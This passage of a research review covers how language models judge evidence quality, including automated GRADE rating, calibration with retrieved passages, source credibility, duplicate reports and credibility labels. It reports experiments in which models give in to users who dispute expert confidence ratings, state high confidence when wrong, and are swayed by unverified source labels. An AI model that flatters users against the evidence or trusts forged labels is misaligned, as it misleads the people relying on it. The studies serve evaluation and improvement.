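Assessing risk of bias is closer to what GRADE needs. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models matched the judgements in published Cochrane reviews 65 percent of the time on average across six categories. They matched the study's own reviewers 74 percent of the time, so the score depends partly on whose judgements are treated as correct. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* found only slight to fair agreement between that older model and Cochrane. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to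 Assess the Risk of Bias*, ChatGPT-4o's overall ratings agreed with human ratings more often than some human reviewers agree with each other, but less often than the most consistent reviewers, who agree roughly 80 percent of the time.

For evidence grades, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Software that gives studies credit for incomplete reporting makes them look better than they are, which can make the final grade too high even when it covers many studies.

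### Assigning a GRADE level

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested a tool called URSE, which partly automates an adapted version of GRADE, on 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE matched the human grade 63.2 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Two human reviewers in an earlier study agreed with each other at the same kappa, though on different evidence.

URSE was 97 percent accurate on imprecision, 90 percent on inconsistency and 73 percent on risk of bias. The first two are easier for software because URSE judges imprecision from the number of participants and inconsistency from I². Core GRADE instead compares the confidence interval with a threshold, which is harder to automate. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review, reports that another tool, EvidenceGRADEr, had an F1 score of 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency. The review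 warns against comparing the two tools directly.

Better reading would not solve the whole problem. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists choices that a human reviewer still has to make or check, including:

- where the baseline risk comes from
- which threshold to use, and the smallest difference that matters for each outcome
- whether to assume one common effect in all the trials
- how much of the evidence can come from high-risk trials before the grade falls

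For vitamin D, changing the threshold alone could raise the grade from low to moderate or high. Even a model that read all 40 trials perfectly could not determine from them which threshold the reviewers wanted. Guyatt expects AI to speed up grading, but only with major input from someone who understands GRADE well. The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool, GRADErater, and sets out its principles in *AI-enabled GRADE* (2026).

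Some systems, such as *GUIDE* (2026), have two AI agents grade the evidence in parallel and send only their disagreements to experts. This catches mistakes unless both agents make them. *GUIDE*'s agents rate risk of bias, indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency, but not publication bias. For vitamin D, where publication bias was the only reason for the lower grade, they could easily agree on "high", and no expert would see the case.

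Tests of automated grading also have to distinguish grading evidence from copying an existing grade. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), agents search medical databases, read abstracts and answer a clinical question. The benchmark compares their answers with the conclusion, certainty and harms reported in a recent Cochrane review. It tests agents both when they can find the review and when they cannot, and only the second case requires them to grade the evidence themselves.

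### Reading a grade from the claim alone

Tayebi Arasteh tested whether language models can grade a claim from its wording alone, which would take much less work than collecting studies. He compiled 45,134 medical claims from six public sources, of which 20,611 had grades. He tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including general models such as Llama 3.3 70B, medical models such as MedGemma 27B, and models trained for step-by-step reasoning.

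He compared two ways of getting a grade. In the first, he recorded the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each claim. He then trained a linear classifier, which calculates a weighted sum of these numbers for each grade, on 14,425 claims. In the second, he asked the model to grade the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. He tested both on 3,093 other claims.

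The main measure for the classifier was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC for "moderate", for example, is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen "moderate" claim a higher score for "moderate" than a randomly chosen claim with a different grade. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect ranking gives 100. Tayebi Arasteh averaged the AUROCs for the four grades.

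| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear readout of activations (median model) | 71.8 | 47.0% |
| Stated grade, no examples (median model) | – | 22.2% |
| Stated grade, eight examples (median model) | – | 21.8% |
| Classifier based on words and letter sequences | 78.9 | – |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25% |
| Always answering "low" | 50 | 48.5% |

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry information about the strength of evidence but do not express it. The gap between 47 and 22 percent is weaker support for this than it seems. As the last row of the table shows, a program that always answered "low" would be slightly more accurate than the median readout, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were "low". The AUROC is better evidence that the activations contain some information about the grades.

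The comparison was also uneven. The readout was trained on thousands of graded claims, whereas the models were given at most eight. Most of the grades reflect only a trial's rank band within one database, which can't be inferred from a sentence about the trial's result. The models had no way to determine how the bands worked, and an expert in GRADE might also have done badly.

The stated grades had almost no correlation with the assigned ones (−0.03 without examples), which is harder to explain by where the bands begin and end. Six of the 22 models gave no usable grades without examples. Tayebi Arasteh notes that other prompts or some training might narrow the gap, and he did not test closed commercial models.

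His further tests suggest that the readout mostly detects vocabulary. The simple word-based classifier had a higher AUROC than the readout of any of the 22 models, and adding the activations to the classifier made it worse. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the best readout and the reasoning models had the weakest, which would be odd if the readout measured an understanding of evidence. When he trained the readout on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its AUROC fell to 52.0, about chance.

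Tayebi Arasteh also reports that the models represent the strength of evidence separately from truth. But in the balanced set of claims used for this result, almost all the low-graded claims came from one source and the high-graded ones from others, so the readout could have separated the grades by source rather than by strength of evidence.

He suggests using a readout or a word-based classifier to flag weakly supported claims for a clinician to check. The median readout classified 70.6 percent of claims correctly, but 72.9 percent of the test claims were weak by his definition, so flagging every claim would have been more accurate. The readout can still help decide which claims to check first, since its AUROC for this task was 69.2. But its failure on a new grading system suggests it would need retraining for each kind of source.

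Models seem to do better when they can read the research. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models used a five-level scale to rate the strength of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer. Most of their ratings were within one level of the experts' consensus. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only 24 ratings, and a model that always chose the middle level would be within one level of the consensus unless the consensus was the highest or lowest level.

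### Where the grade has to come from

Grading a claim requires information beyond its wording. "Vitamin D reduces acute respiratory infections" had a high grade in 2017 and a moderate one in 2021, so a method that uses only the wording could not give the right grade in both years.

A model could recall a published grade from its training, but the grade might be outdated. It could also work out a new grade from the studies if someone specified the threshold and the other choices on Guyatt's list. If experts have published a current grade for the exact claim, the safest option is to copy it with its reasons. Otherwise, the record should mark the grade as machine-made and include the choices behind it.

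### How a bad record reaches the user

An assistant that repeats a record accurately can still mislead the user if the record is wrong. Suppose software takes the 2017 paper's "high" grade, which applies to the main result, and attaches it to the odds ratio of 0.30 for severely deficient people. The assistant would then tell a deficient user that there is strong evidence for a large benefit. Checking the answer against the record would not reveal the mistake. With free-text retrieval, the model would at least have the surrounding sentences and might notice which result the grade applied to.

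Records could reduce this risk by storing the software's confidence in its extraction separately from the evidence grade. If the extraction confidence were low, the assistant could open the linked passage before answering.

The provenance should also name the model and version that wrote the record. If a curator discovered that one version often reversed treatments and comparisons, other software could find every record that version wrote and check it again.

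## Do models weigh the quality of evidence in ordinary retrieved text?

Claim records are worth adding only if models do worse without them. A record would add little if a model could read ordinary passages about vitamin D, work out that the 2025 analysis replaced the 2017 one, and become less confident because small trials seem to be missing. Most experiments suggest that models do only part of this. They can usually pick out the better source when asked, but their answers often don't reflect that judgment.

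### Confidence with good and bad passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured calibration under free-text retrieval in four small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each general-knowledge question, the models received three Wikipedia passages, then gave an answer and a percentage confidence. The expected calibration error, averaged over four sets of questions, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 across models and search methods.

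To find the cause, the team gave models one passage that contained the answer and then added two bad ones. Passages supporting a wrong answer did the most damage, sharply raising calibration error while average confidence hardly changed. Passages that were on topic but didn't answer the question made the models more confident, and so did unrelated passages. More text seems to have increased confidence even when it contained nothing useful. This is a problem with similarity search, which often returns passages that are merely on topic.

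Liu and colleagues then wrote three rules. A model should ignore irrelevant passages, rely on its own knowledge when no passage helps, and also rely on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other. They had each model judge the passages before answering, kept about 2,000 responses that followed the rules and had well-placed confidence, and trained the model on them. These are the averages for the four models on questions with deliberately bad passages:

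| Method | Expected calibration error | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 0.41 | 66% |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 64% |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 65% |
| Training that includes the judgements of passages | 0.30 | 73% |

Accuracy stayed the same or improved in three of the four models, so the gain is mainly in calibration. Calibration also improved with passages from a real search, where the error fell from 0.49 to 0.30, though that is still large. The rule about contradictions would also be wrong for vitamin D. The 2017 and 2025 papers disagree, and a model that fell back on its own knowledge might well repeat the older, more widely cited result. The model should prefer the later analysis, but it can do so only if it has the dates and information about how the two papers are related.

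Models respond somewhat to the strength of evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o pairs of passages that contained the same correct answer but differed in reliability. Both models stated more confidence when the passage came from a reputable source, was more detailed or more recent, or described a controlled experiment, but their accuracy and calibration did not reliably improve. False evidence could also be persuasive. When GPT-3.5 received incorrect working for school maths problems, it was right 2 percent of the time but stated 93 percent confidence on average.

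### Reading the studies behind a review

Medical reviewers have to combine studies of uneven quality, which is harder than finding an answer in a passage. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this task using MedEvidence, 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how a treatment compares with an alternative on one outcome, such as whether a device that closes a hole in the heart prevents more strokes than drugs do. The model receives the studies the reviewers used and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

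Of 24 models, DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers' conclusion in 62.4 percent of cases, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4 percent. Accuracy was higher where the reviewers had given the evidence a higher GRADE level. It was lowest where the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, because the models tended to choose a definite answer instead. Asking the models to summarise each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem. Models trained on medical text did no better than the general models they came from, and DeepSeek V3 beat DeepSeek R1, its reasoning counterpart.

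Polzak and colleagues plausibly conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak findings, but some of the gap has other causes. The models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and the abstracts of the rest. Abstracts often leave out the flaws that make reviewers doubt a result, such as participants dropping out. Reviewers also have to decide how much imprecision makes an effect "uncertain", and that threshold isn't in the studies.

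DeepSeek V3 answered the question from each study alone, and a study counted as agreeing with the review if that answer matched the review's conclusion. When every study agreed, the model was right 92 percent of the time with all the studies together, which is hardly surprising because it had already reached the right answer from each one. When no study agreed, it was right 41 percent of the time. This result is more interesting, because in those cases the model reached a conclusion that it had not drawn from any single study.

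The MedEvidence scores are also more than a year old, and much stronger models have since appeared. *EvidenceAgentBench* uses review conclusions published from July 2026, which current models are less likely to have memorised. But it has few questions, and nobody has yet compared its automated judges with physicians.

Better evidence on recent models comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on hypotheses such as "this drug makes this gene less active in this type of cancer cell". The team withheld the experiment that settled each hypothesis, showed the models up to 16 results from related experiments, and had them state a probability that the hypothesis was true.

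Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74 percent. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 percent, because their probabilities were generally too low. The test's design is partly responsible. Half of its hypotheses are true, but most drugs probably don't affect most genes, so a low starting probability is a reasonable guess. Telling the models to start from 50 percent improved calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

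Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moves the model, a measure that doesn't depend on the starting probability. They compared the change in the model's log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size. A slope of 0.5 means that when a model multiplies its odds by 9, it should have multiplied them by 3. Every model had a slope below 1, so they all overreacted to single results. Qwen3 30B had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning first. After training that rewarded good Brier scores, the same model reached 0.89, and the two frontier models were in between.

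With this error, an assistant that reads about one new vitamin D trial might treat it as reversing a pooled estimate from 40 others, when it may justify only a small adjustment. Training seems to correct much of this, though not all of the improvement carries over to new subjects. When the team trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on another, the model remained fairly well calibrated but lost most of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

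### Recognising a weak source and acting on it

A model might use weak evidence because it fails to detect the weakness, or because it detects the weakness and uses the evidence anyway. A label such as "this source is unreliable" helps in the first case but may be useless in the second.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a lot of the second problem. They made up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could already know the answers, and had GPT-4o write documents about them in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction site. Each document came with a web address, except for some rambling ones of unknown origin. The prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents. The table shows how often they failed to handle the documents of unknown origin correctly:

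| Model | Unknown source alone; should decline to answer | Unknown source contradicts Britannica; should follow Britannica | Summary from both; should leave out the unknown source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |

When given a single dubious source, every model failed at least 37 percent of the time, whichever source it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, with posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. o3 always repeated the unknown source when it had nothing else, but almost never preferred it to Britannica. It could therefore distinguish the sources by quality, but this affected its answers only when a better source was available.

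Reasoning models did much better than the others at resolving contradictions, probably because they could compare the sources before answering. Reasoning helped less with writing summaries, where o3 did worse than GPT-4o. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. In another, where two news articles disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, it wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still answered "I don't know".

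When the only source is dubious, this strict test counts only declining to answer as correct. Some users would rather hear what the source says, with a warning, but the assistant would then have to give that warning, which is the kind of calibrated communication in question.

*Impossible statistics.* Judging a source by its web address is fairly easy. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models also check a source's numbers. They wrote workplace conversations in which four sources give conflicting estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One of them, an analyst, describes a sound method but sometimes reports statistics that can't be right. In one version, the analyst surveys 2,400 customers and reports 75 percent with a confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03, but a sample of that size would give an interval more than 3 points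 wide.

Their source preference index shows how far a model's estimate moves towards the analyst's:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the others. The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the others' average and 1 if it matches the analyst's estimate. In one conversation, the others averaged about 82 percent and the analyst said 49. An estimate of 55 would give (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82, meaning the model would have moved most of the way from the others' average to the analyst's estimate.

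When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, the results were as follows:

| Model | SPI, valid statistics | SPI, impossible statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Impossible statistics were therefore almost as persuasive as valid ones. All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time when they reviewed the analyst's message by itself, though they were much worse at spotting an impossible p-value in a marketing example, and in every review they also found fault with valid claims. In the full conversation, the models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12 to 29 percent of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half to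 three-quarters of the time. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" and then gave the analyst significant weight.

Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts that told the models to check the statistics. They report that models that then trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less, but their figures show that the drop was much larger for impossible statistics in two cases. A prompt to verify that each source's numbers were consistent lowered Opus 4.5's index by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones. A checklist of the exact errors to look for lowered GPT-5.4's index by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively. For the other models, the prompts either did little or affected both kinds of statistics.

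A claim record could contain the same kind of error. If a curator typed 0.49 instead of 0.94 for vitamin D, the estimate would lie outside its interval of 0.88 to 1.00. An assistant that read this record along with several others might miss the error. Ordinary software could catch it with one comparison, which is a reason to store the numbers in separate fields.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether 13 models, some of them recent, could recognize which source had the better track record and whether they used that record when choosing between reports. In their invented scenarios, two sources make conflicting reports. One was right in 7 of its last 8 reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it would go with. They then swapped the records and scored how much the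 model's choices changed, from 0 if it ignored the records to 100 if it always followed the better one.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Change in choice after the swap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues do not treat either choice as correct. But a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss between two answers, so following the other source seems clearly right if the reports are otherwise alike. On that view, GPT-6 Sol's behaviour is ideal, and the claim that models recognise good sources without using them is out of date for this simple case. The SMeL Test and MedEvidence used models from well before GPT-6 Sol, so their error rates probably overstate those of current models.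 Still, Zhang and colleagues' scenarios give the track record in numbers, which retrieved text rarely does.

The team then tried to make three Qwen models use the records more. The two larger ones responded strongly, but not to the change that advocates of claim records might expect:

| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 5 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 26 | 14 |
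| The same facts, arranged as a structured record | 25 | 18 |
| The structured record and a rule for weighing evidence | 64 | 65 |

The figures again show the change in choice after the swap. Restating the facts helped, and so did a general rule for using them, but arranging them as a record made no clear difference. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 9B, never shifted by more than 1 point. If this holds more widely, a claim record helps because it states facts that passages omit and tells the model how to use them, and its format matters much less. The record format did make both larger models more sensitive to whether two reports had separate origins.

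### Several reports with one origin

How strongly three agreeing reports support a claim depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a claim starts at 50 percent and each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three independent reports in favour raise the probability to about 86 percent. If two of them merely repeat the first, the probability rises only to 65 percent. The three vitamin D papers fall in between, because each added new trials to mostly the same pool.

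Many models take into account where each report came from when the text states it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5 27B's choices by 2 percentage points, and having a second person pass on the same observation changed them by 6. Giving the second person a separate observation changed them by a further 59 points. This last effect was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. But when the scenarios also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, GPT-6 Sol's response to independence fell to less than 1 point, so a model can respond to shared origins in one setting and disregard them in another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found signs that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence.

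*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with conflicting information from invented sources. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference. A model could therefore favor a health claim that appears on several blogs over a single Cochrane review that contradicts it.

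Medical papers are a harder case because two publications from one trial may share no sentences, for example when one reports the main result and the other a subgroup. Under the Cochrane Handbook, reviewers should link such papers and treat them as one study, while keeping whatever each adds. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether language models respect these links when they check medical claims. The models gave papers from the same trial too much weight, and again the problem lay less in recognising the shared trial than in using that information.

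Removing duplicates before the model reads them only partly solves the problem. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that grouping news reports by event would merge copies with independent confirmations. Journalists' two-source rule counts independent sources rather than publications.

Another remedy is to instruct the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction in 2,976 simulated situations where they could calculate the correct probability exactly. How much it helped depended on how the model behaved without it, since the instruction can do little for a model that already discounts copies. Following the instruction more closely also did not always bring a model's probabilities closer to the correct ones. Researchers who test provenance records should therefore check the final probabilities,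 not just whether the model's answer mentions that two papers share a trial.

Source labels can also be abused, because anyone could write "source: Cochrane" above a passage. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a message's claimed source changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing in the conversation verified that source. Signed nanopublications would at least let software confirm who published a record.

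### When retrieved passages help

When free-text retrieval gives poor results, the problem often starts with the search. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,482 judgements about passages and answers for 200 medical questions. Of the top 16 passages, 22 percent contained information that a good answer needed, and for 31 percent of the questions none of the 16 did. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 8B used them in its answer.

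Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. GPT-4o's share of factual responses fell from 68 to 62 percent, and Llama's from 39.5 to 38.5 percent. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were relevant. Statements that cited a relevant passage were more likely to be true, by 9 percentage points for Llama but only 2 for GPT-4o.

The team then improved the search by having the model write a rationale first and by filtering out passages that a trained classifier judged irrelevant. These are the changes in accuracy on five sets of medical exam questions, compared with using no retrieval:

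| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 points | +6.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Better passages helped every model, but the strongest one still did no better than it did without passages. It probably knew most of the answers already, so the passages could mainly distract it. Exam questions are an unfavourable test for retrieval because they cover settled knowledge. A model trained before 2025 would need retrieval to know about the latest vitamin D analysis, for example. The team measured only accuracy and did not check whether the models' confidence matched it.

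Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, also found that results depended on how well the source matched the question. Abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, helped models check claims from research papers but often misled them on broader public-health claims. The team also asked language models for only a verdict of supported, contradicted or unaddressed. Their F1 score, averaged over the three verdicts, was 0.33 with the claim alone, 0.34 with retrieved abstracts and 0.65 with the reference evidence that came with each claim.

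The models could therefore use good evidence when they had it. Results with reference evidence are an upper limit, because people chose that evidence for its relevance to the claim. A curated claim record would have the same advantage, so to show that provenance and grades themselves help, researchers would have to compare the records with equally relevant passages that lack only those details.

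## Does it help to put grades and credibility labels in the prompt?

Koneru and colleagues came close to that comparison in their experiment on the U.S. National Climate Assessment, because they added the parts of a record to the prompt one at a time. The assessment's authors publish three things with each key message: a summary of the evidence, an account of the uncertainties and research gaps, and a statement of how confident they are and why. For each of the 770 claims, the team wrote four versions of the prompt:

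1. the claim alone
2. the claim and the evidence summary
3. the claim, the evidence summary and the research gaps
4. all of these and the confidence statement

Nineteen open-weight models, from Gemma 3 270M to Qwen2.5 32B, then rated the confidence level of each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The team calculated the probability each model gave to each of the four options, rather than having it write out an answer. It counted the most probable option as the model's answer and used all four probabilities to calculate the ranked probability score.

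### When the user disagrees

Each version also came with four kinds of user. One asked for the rating. The other three disputed it by claiming to know the field, by asking whether the model was overestimating, or by reporting that several researchers considered the evidence limited. These three argued for "low" on the 587 claims that the experts had rated very high or high, and for "very high" on the other 183. This was always the level furthest from the experts' rating, so a model that always gave in would score zero.

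With a neutral user, extra material usually improved both accuracy and the ranked probability score. With a user who cited other researchers, the models differed:

| Model | Claim alone | With evidence summary | With research gaps too | With confidence statement too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
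| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Evidence helped Mistral and Qwen resist the user, but it made Llama and Gemma more likely to give in unless the prompt also included the experts' confidence statement. Even with that statement, Llama and Gemma were less accurate than a program that always answered "high", which would be right 54 percent of the time. Qwen2.5 32B, one of the largest models, was right only 66.5 percent of the time.

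Some models that gave in were also very confident. Gemma 3 4B got every claim wrong when it had the claim alone and the user cited other researchers, yet in every condition its probabilities were about as concentrated as a 90/10 split between two adjacent levels. The much smaller Gemma 3 270M's answers may not have depended on either the user's view or the claim. Its accuracy was 54.2 percent whether or not the user cited researchers, which is almost exactly the score for always answering "high".

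### Why a list of gaps can backfire

Koneru and colleagues suggest that presenting research gaps without the experts' confidence rating leaves more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. This is plausible because experts can list gaps for any claim, even one they rate very high, and the confidence rating shows how much those gaps matter. Without the rating, a model could use the list to agree with a user who calls the evidence thin. For example, if a vitamin D record mentioned the missing trials but left out the "moderate" grade, an assistant might be too ready to agree that the existing trials are worthless.

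But the gaps explain only part of the drop. Gemma 3 12B lost 10.3 points with the evidence summary added and another 4.9 with the gaps. If gaps do harm because they favor the answer the user is arguing for, they should help a model resist a user who argues for "very high". The published accuracies combine both directions, so they don't show whether this happens.

The confidence statement, which produced large gains, uses the same terms as the answer options, so it often contains the answer. The fourth version therefore mainly tests whether a model keeps to a grade in its prompt, not whether it can judge evidence. Keeping to a grade is still useful if the grade is sound. But the experts' grade always came with their reasons and after all the other material, so the experiment can't show whether a short record with only the claim and the word "high" would work as well.

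The experiment used accuracy and a probability score to measure agreement with experts, but it did not measure the wording of answers. It also included no false grades, so a model could get a perfect score by copying whatever grade was in the prompt.

### Labels on passages

Most other experiments attach a credibility label to a passage instead of grading a claim. In an early example, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, wrote "high", "medium" or "low" credibility before each retrieved passage. The label started from how well the passage matched the question. For questions about current events, the team lowered it if the passage was old. For questions about news, it could be no higher than the reliability of the source. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions:

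| Model | Plain passages | Most relevant passages first | Credibility labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 41.2% | 46.3% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 45.1% | 41.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.1% | 42.9% | 40.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.1% | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained without labels | 36.7% | 44.3% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with labels | – | – | 58.4% |

Labels raised the average score of every model that had not been trained to use them. For all of these models except ChatGPT, putting the most relevant passages first helped more. The largest gain from labels came when they contained information about sources. On news questions where half the articles were fake, labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 34 to 60 percent, but Llama 2 7B's only from 22.5 to 25.4 percent.

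Pan and colleagues concluded that models need training to use labels, so they made about 15,000 training examples. A search program scored how closely each document or sentence matched a question, and they used the scores to assign high, medium and low labels. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled passages and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations.

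The training greatly increased accuracy, but the labels may not explain all of the gain. The comparison model trained without labels learned from the original short answers, so it also lacked GPT-3.5's explanations. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the explanations would require a model trained on explanations without labels, or on labels in random order.

The training labels measured relevance rather than credibility. A blog post falsely claiming that vitamin D prevents all colds would get a "high" label because it closely matches a question about vitamin D and colds. The skill did transfer to labels based on age and source, which is encouraging. But training a model to rely on whatever is most on topic could reinforce a weakness that free-text retrieval already has.

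Combining relevance, age and source in one word causes another problem. Pan and colleagues also tried deleting the passages labelled "low". This worked better than labels for all six untrained models on questions about current events, probably because it removed outdated articles, but worse for all six on news questions with many fake articles. The second result is surprising because deleting fake articles should help, but some genuine articles may have been labelled "low" because they matched the question poorly. Separate fields for relevance, date and source would avoid this.

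More levels did not help either. A scale from 0 to 9 gave lower accuracy than three levels in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four untrained models and four sets of questions. Pan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so a correct answer given with far too much confidence would still have received full marks.

### Labels from agreement between passages

Someone or something has to set the labels. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, let software do it by assuming that credible passages resemble one another. The software turns the passages into lists of numbers, as in free-text retrieval, and measures the squared distance δ between each pair. It then estimates how far each passage is from an imaginary true one. For passage 1 in a group of three, the estimate is

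d₁ = (δ₁₂ + δ₁₃ − δ₂₃) / 2

A passage's credibility score is 1/d, where d is its distance from the imaginary true passage, so closer passages score higher. Suppose passages 1 and 2 are 2 apart, and passage 3 is 5 from each of them. Then d₁ and d₂ are both (2 + 5 − 5) / 2 = 1, and d₃ is (5 + 5 − 2) / 2 = 4. Passages 1 and 2 get a score of 1, and passage 3 gets 0.25.

The team used these scores in two ways. One was to write them in the prompt as low, medium or high credibility. Different software for measuring similarity gave different labels, so the team prompted the model once with each set and chose the answer most similar to the others. The second way was to change the model's attention, which controls how much each part of the prompt influences the next word, so that passages with higher scores had more influence. These are the average accuracies on four sets of short questions:

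| Model | No scores | Scores as text | Scores applied to attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 59.3% | 63.4% | 61.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 57.9% | 65.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 44.2% | 61.5% | 49.1% |

However, on the hardest set, Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 26.6 to 22.6 percent with text labels. The comparison between the text and attention methods is also unfair, because the text method chooses among several answers, which can raise accuracy even if the labels are useless. Adila and colleagues did not report a test with the same number of prompts and either no labels or shuffled ones. They measured accuracy and, for one dataset, citation quality, but not calibration.

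The scoring formula works only if passages make independent mistakes. If passages 1 and 2 were exact copies, the distance between them would be 0, and the formula would estimate that both were at distance 0 from the truth. Ten news articles repeating one press release would therefore look extremely credible. If the 2025 vitamin D analysis were grouped with the 2017 paper and several articles about that paper, it could get the lowest score because, as the update, it differs from the others. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when most passages are unreliable, but they consider this rare in practice.

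### Asking the model to judge its own sources

A model can also assign the labels itself. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tried this in a small addition to *ConflictScore*, their study of conflicting sources. Their software splits an answer into single claims, checks each claim against each retrieved document, and marks a claim as conflicted if some documents support it and others contradict it. The model then gets a list of the conflicts and answers again.

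They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Given ten documents from a web search, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered 82.60 percent of the questions correctly. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the evidence raised this to 83.87 percent, and the list of conflicts raised it to 85.03 percent. When the model also judged how trustworthy each document was before answering again, accuracy was 85.19 percent, which is about one more correct answer on a test of roughly 800 questions.

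Credibility labels could still be useful despite this result. The model rated documents it could already read, so its ratings added no outside information. A label that does add some, such as "the journal has retracted this paper", might help much more.

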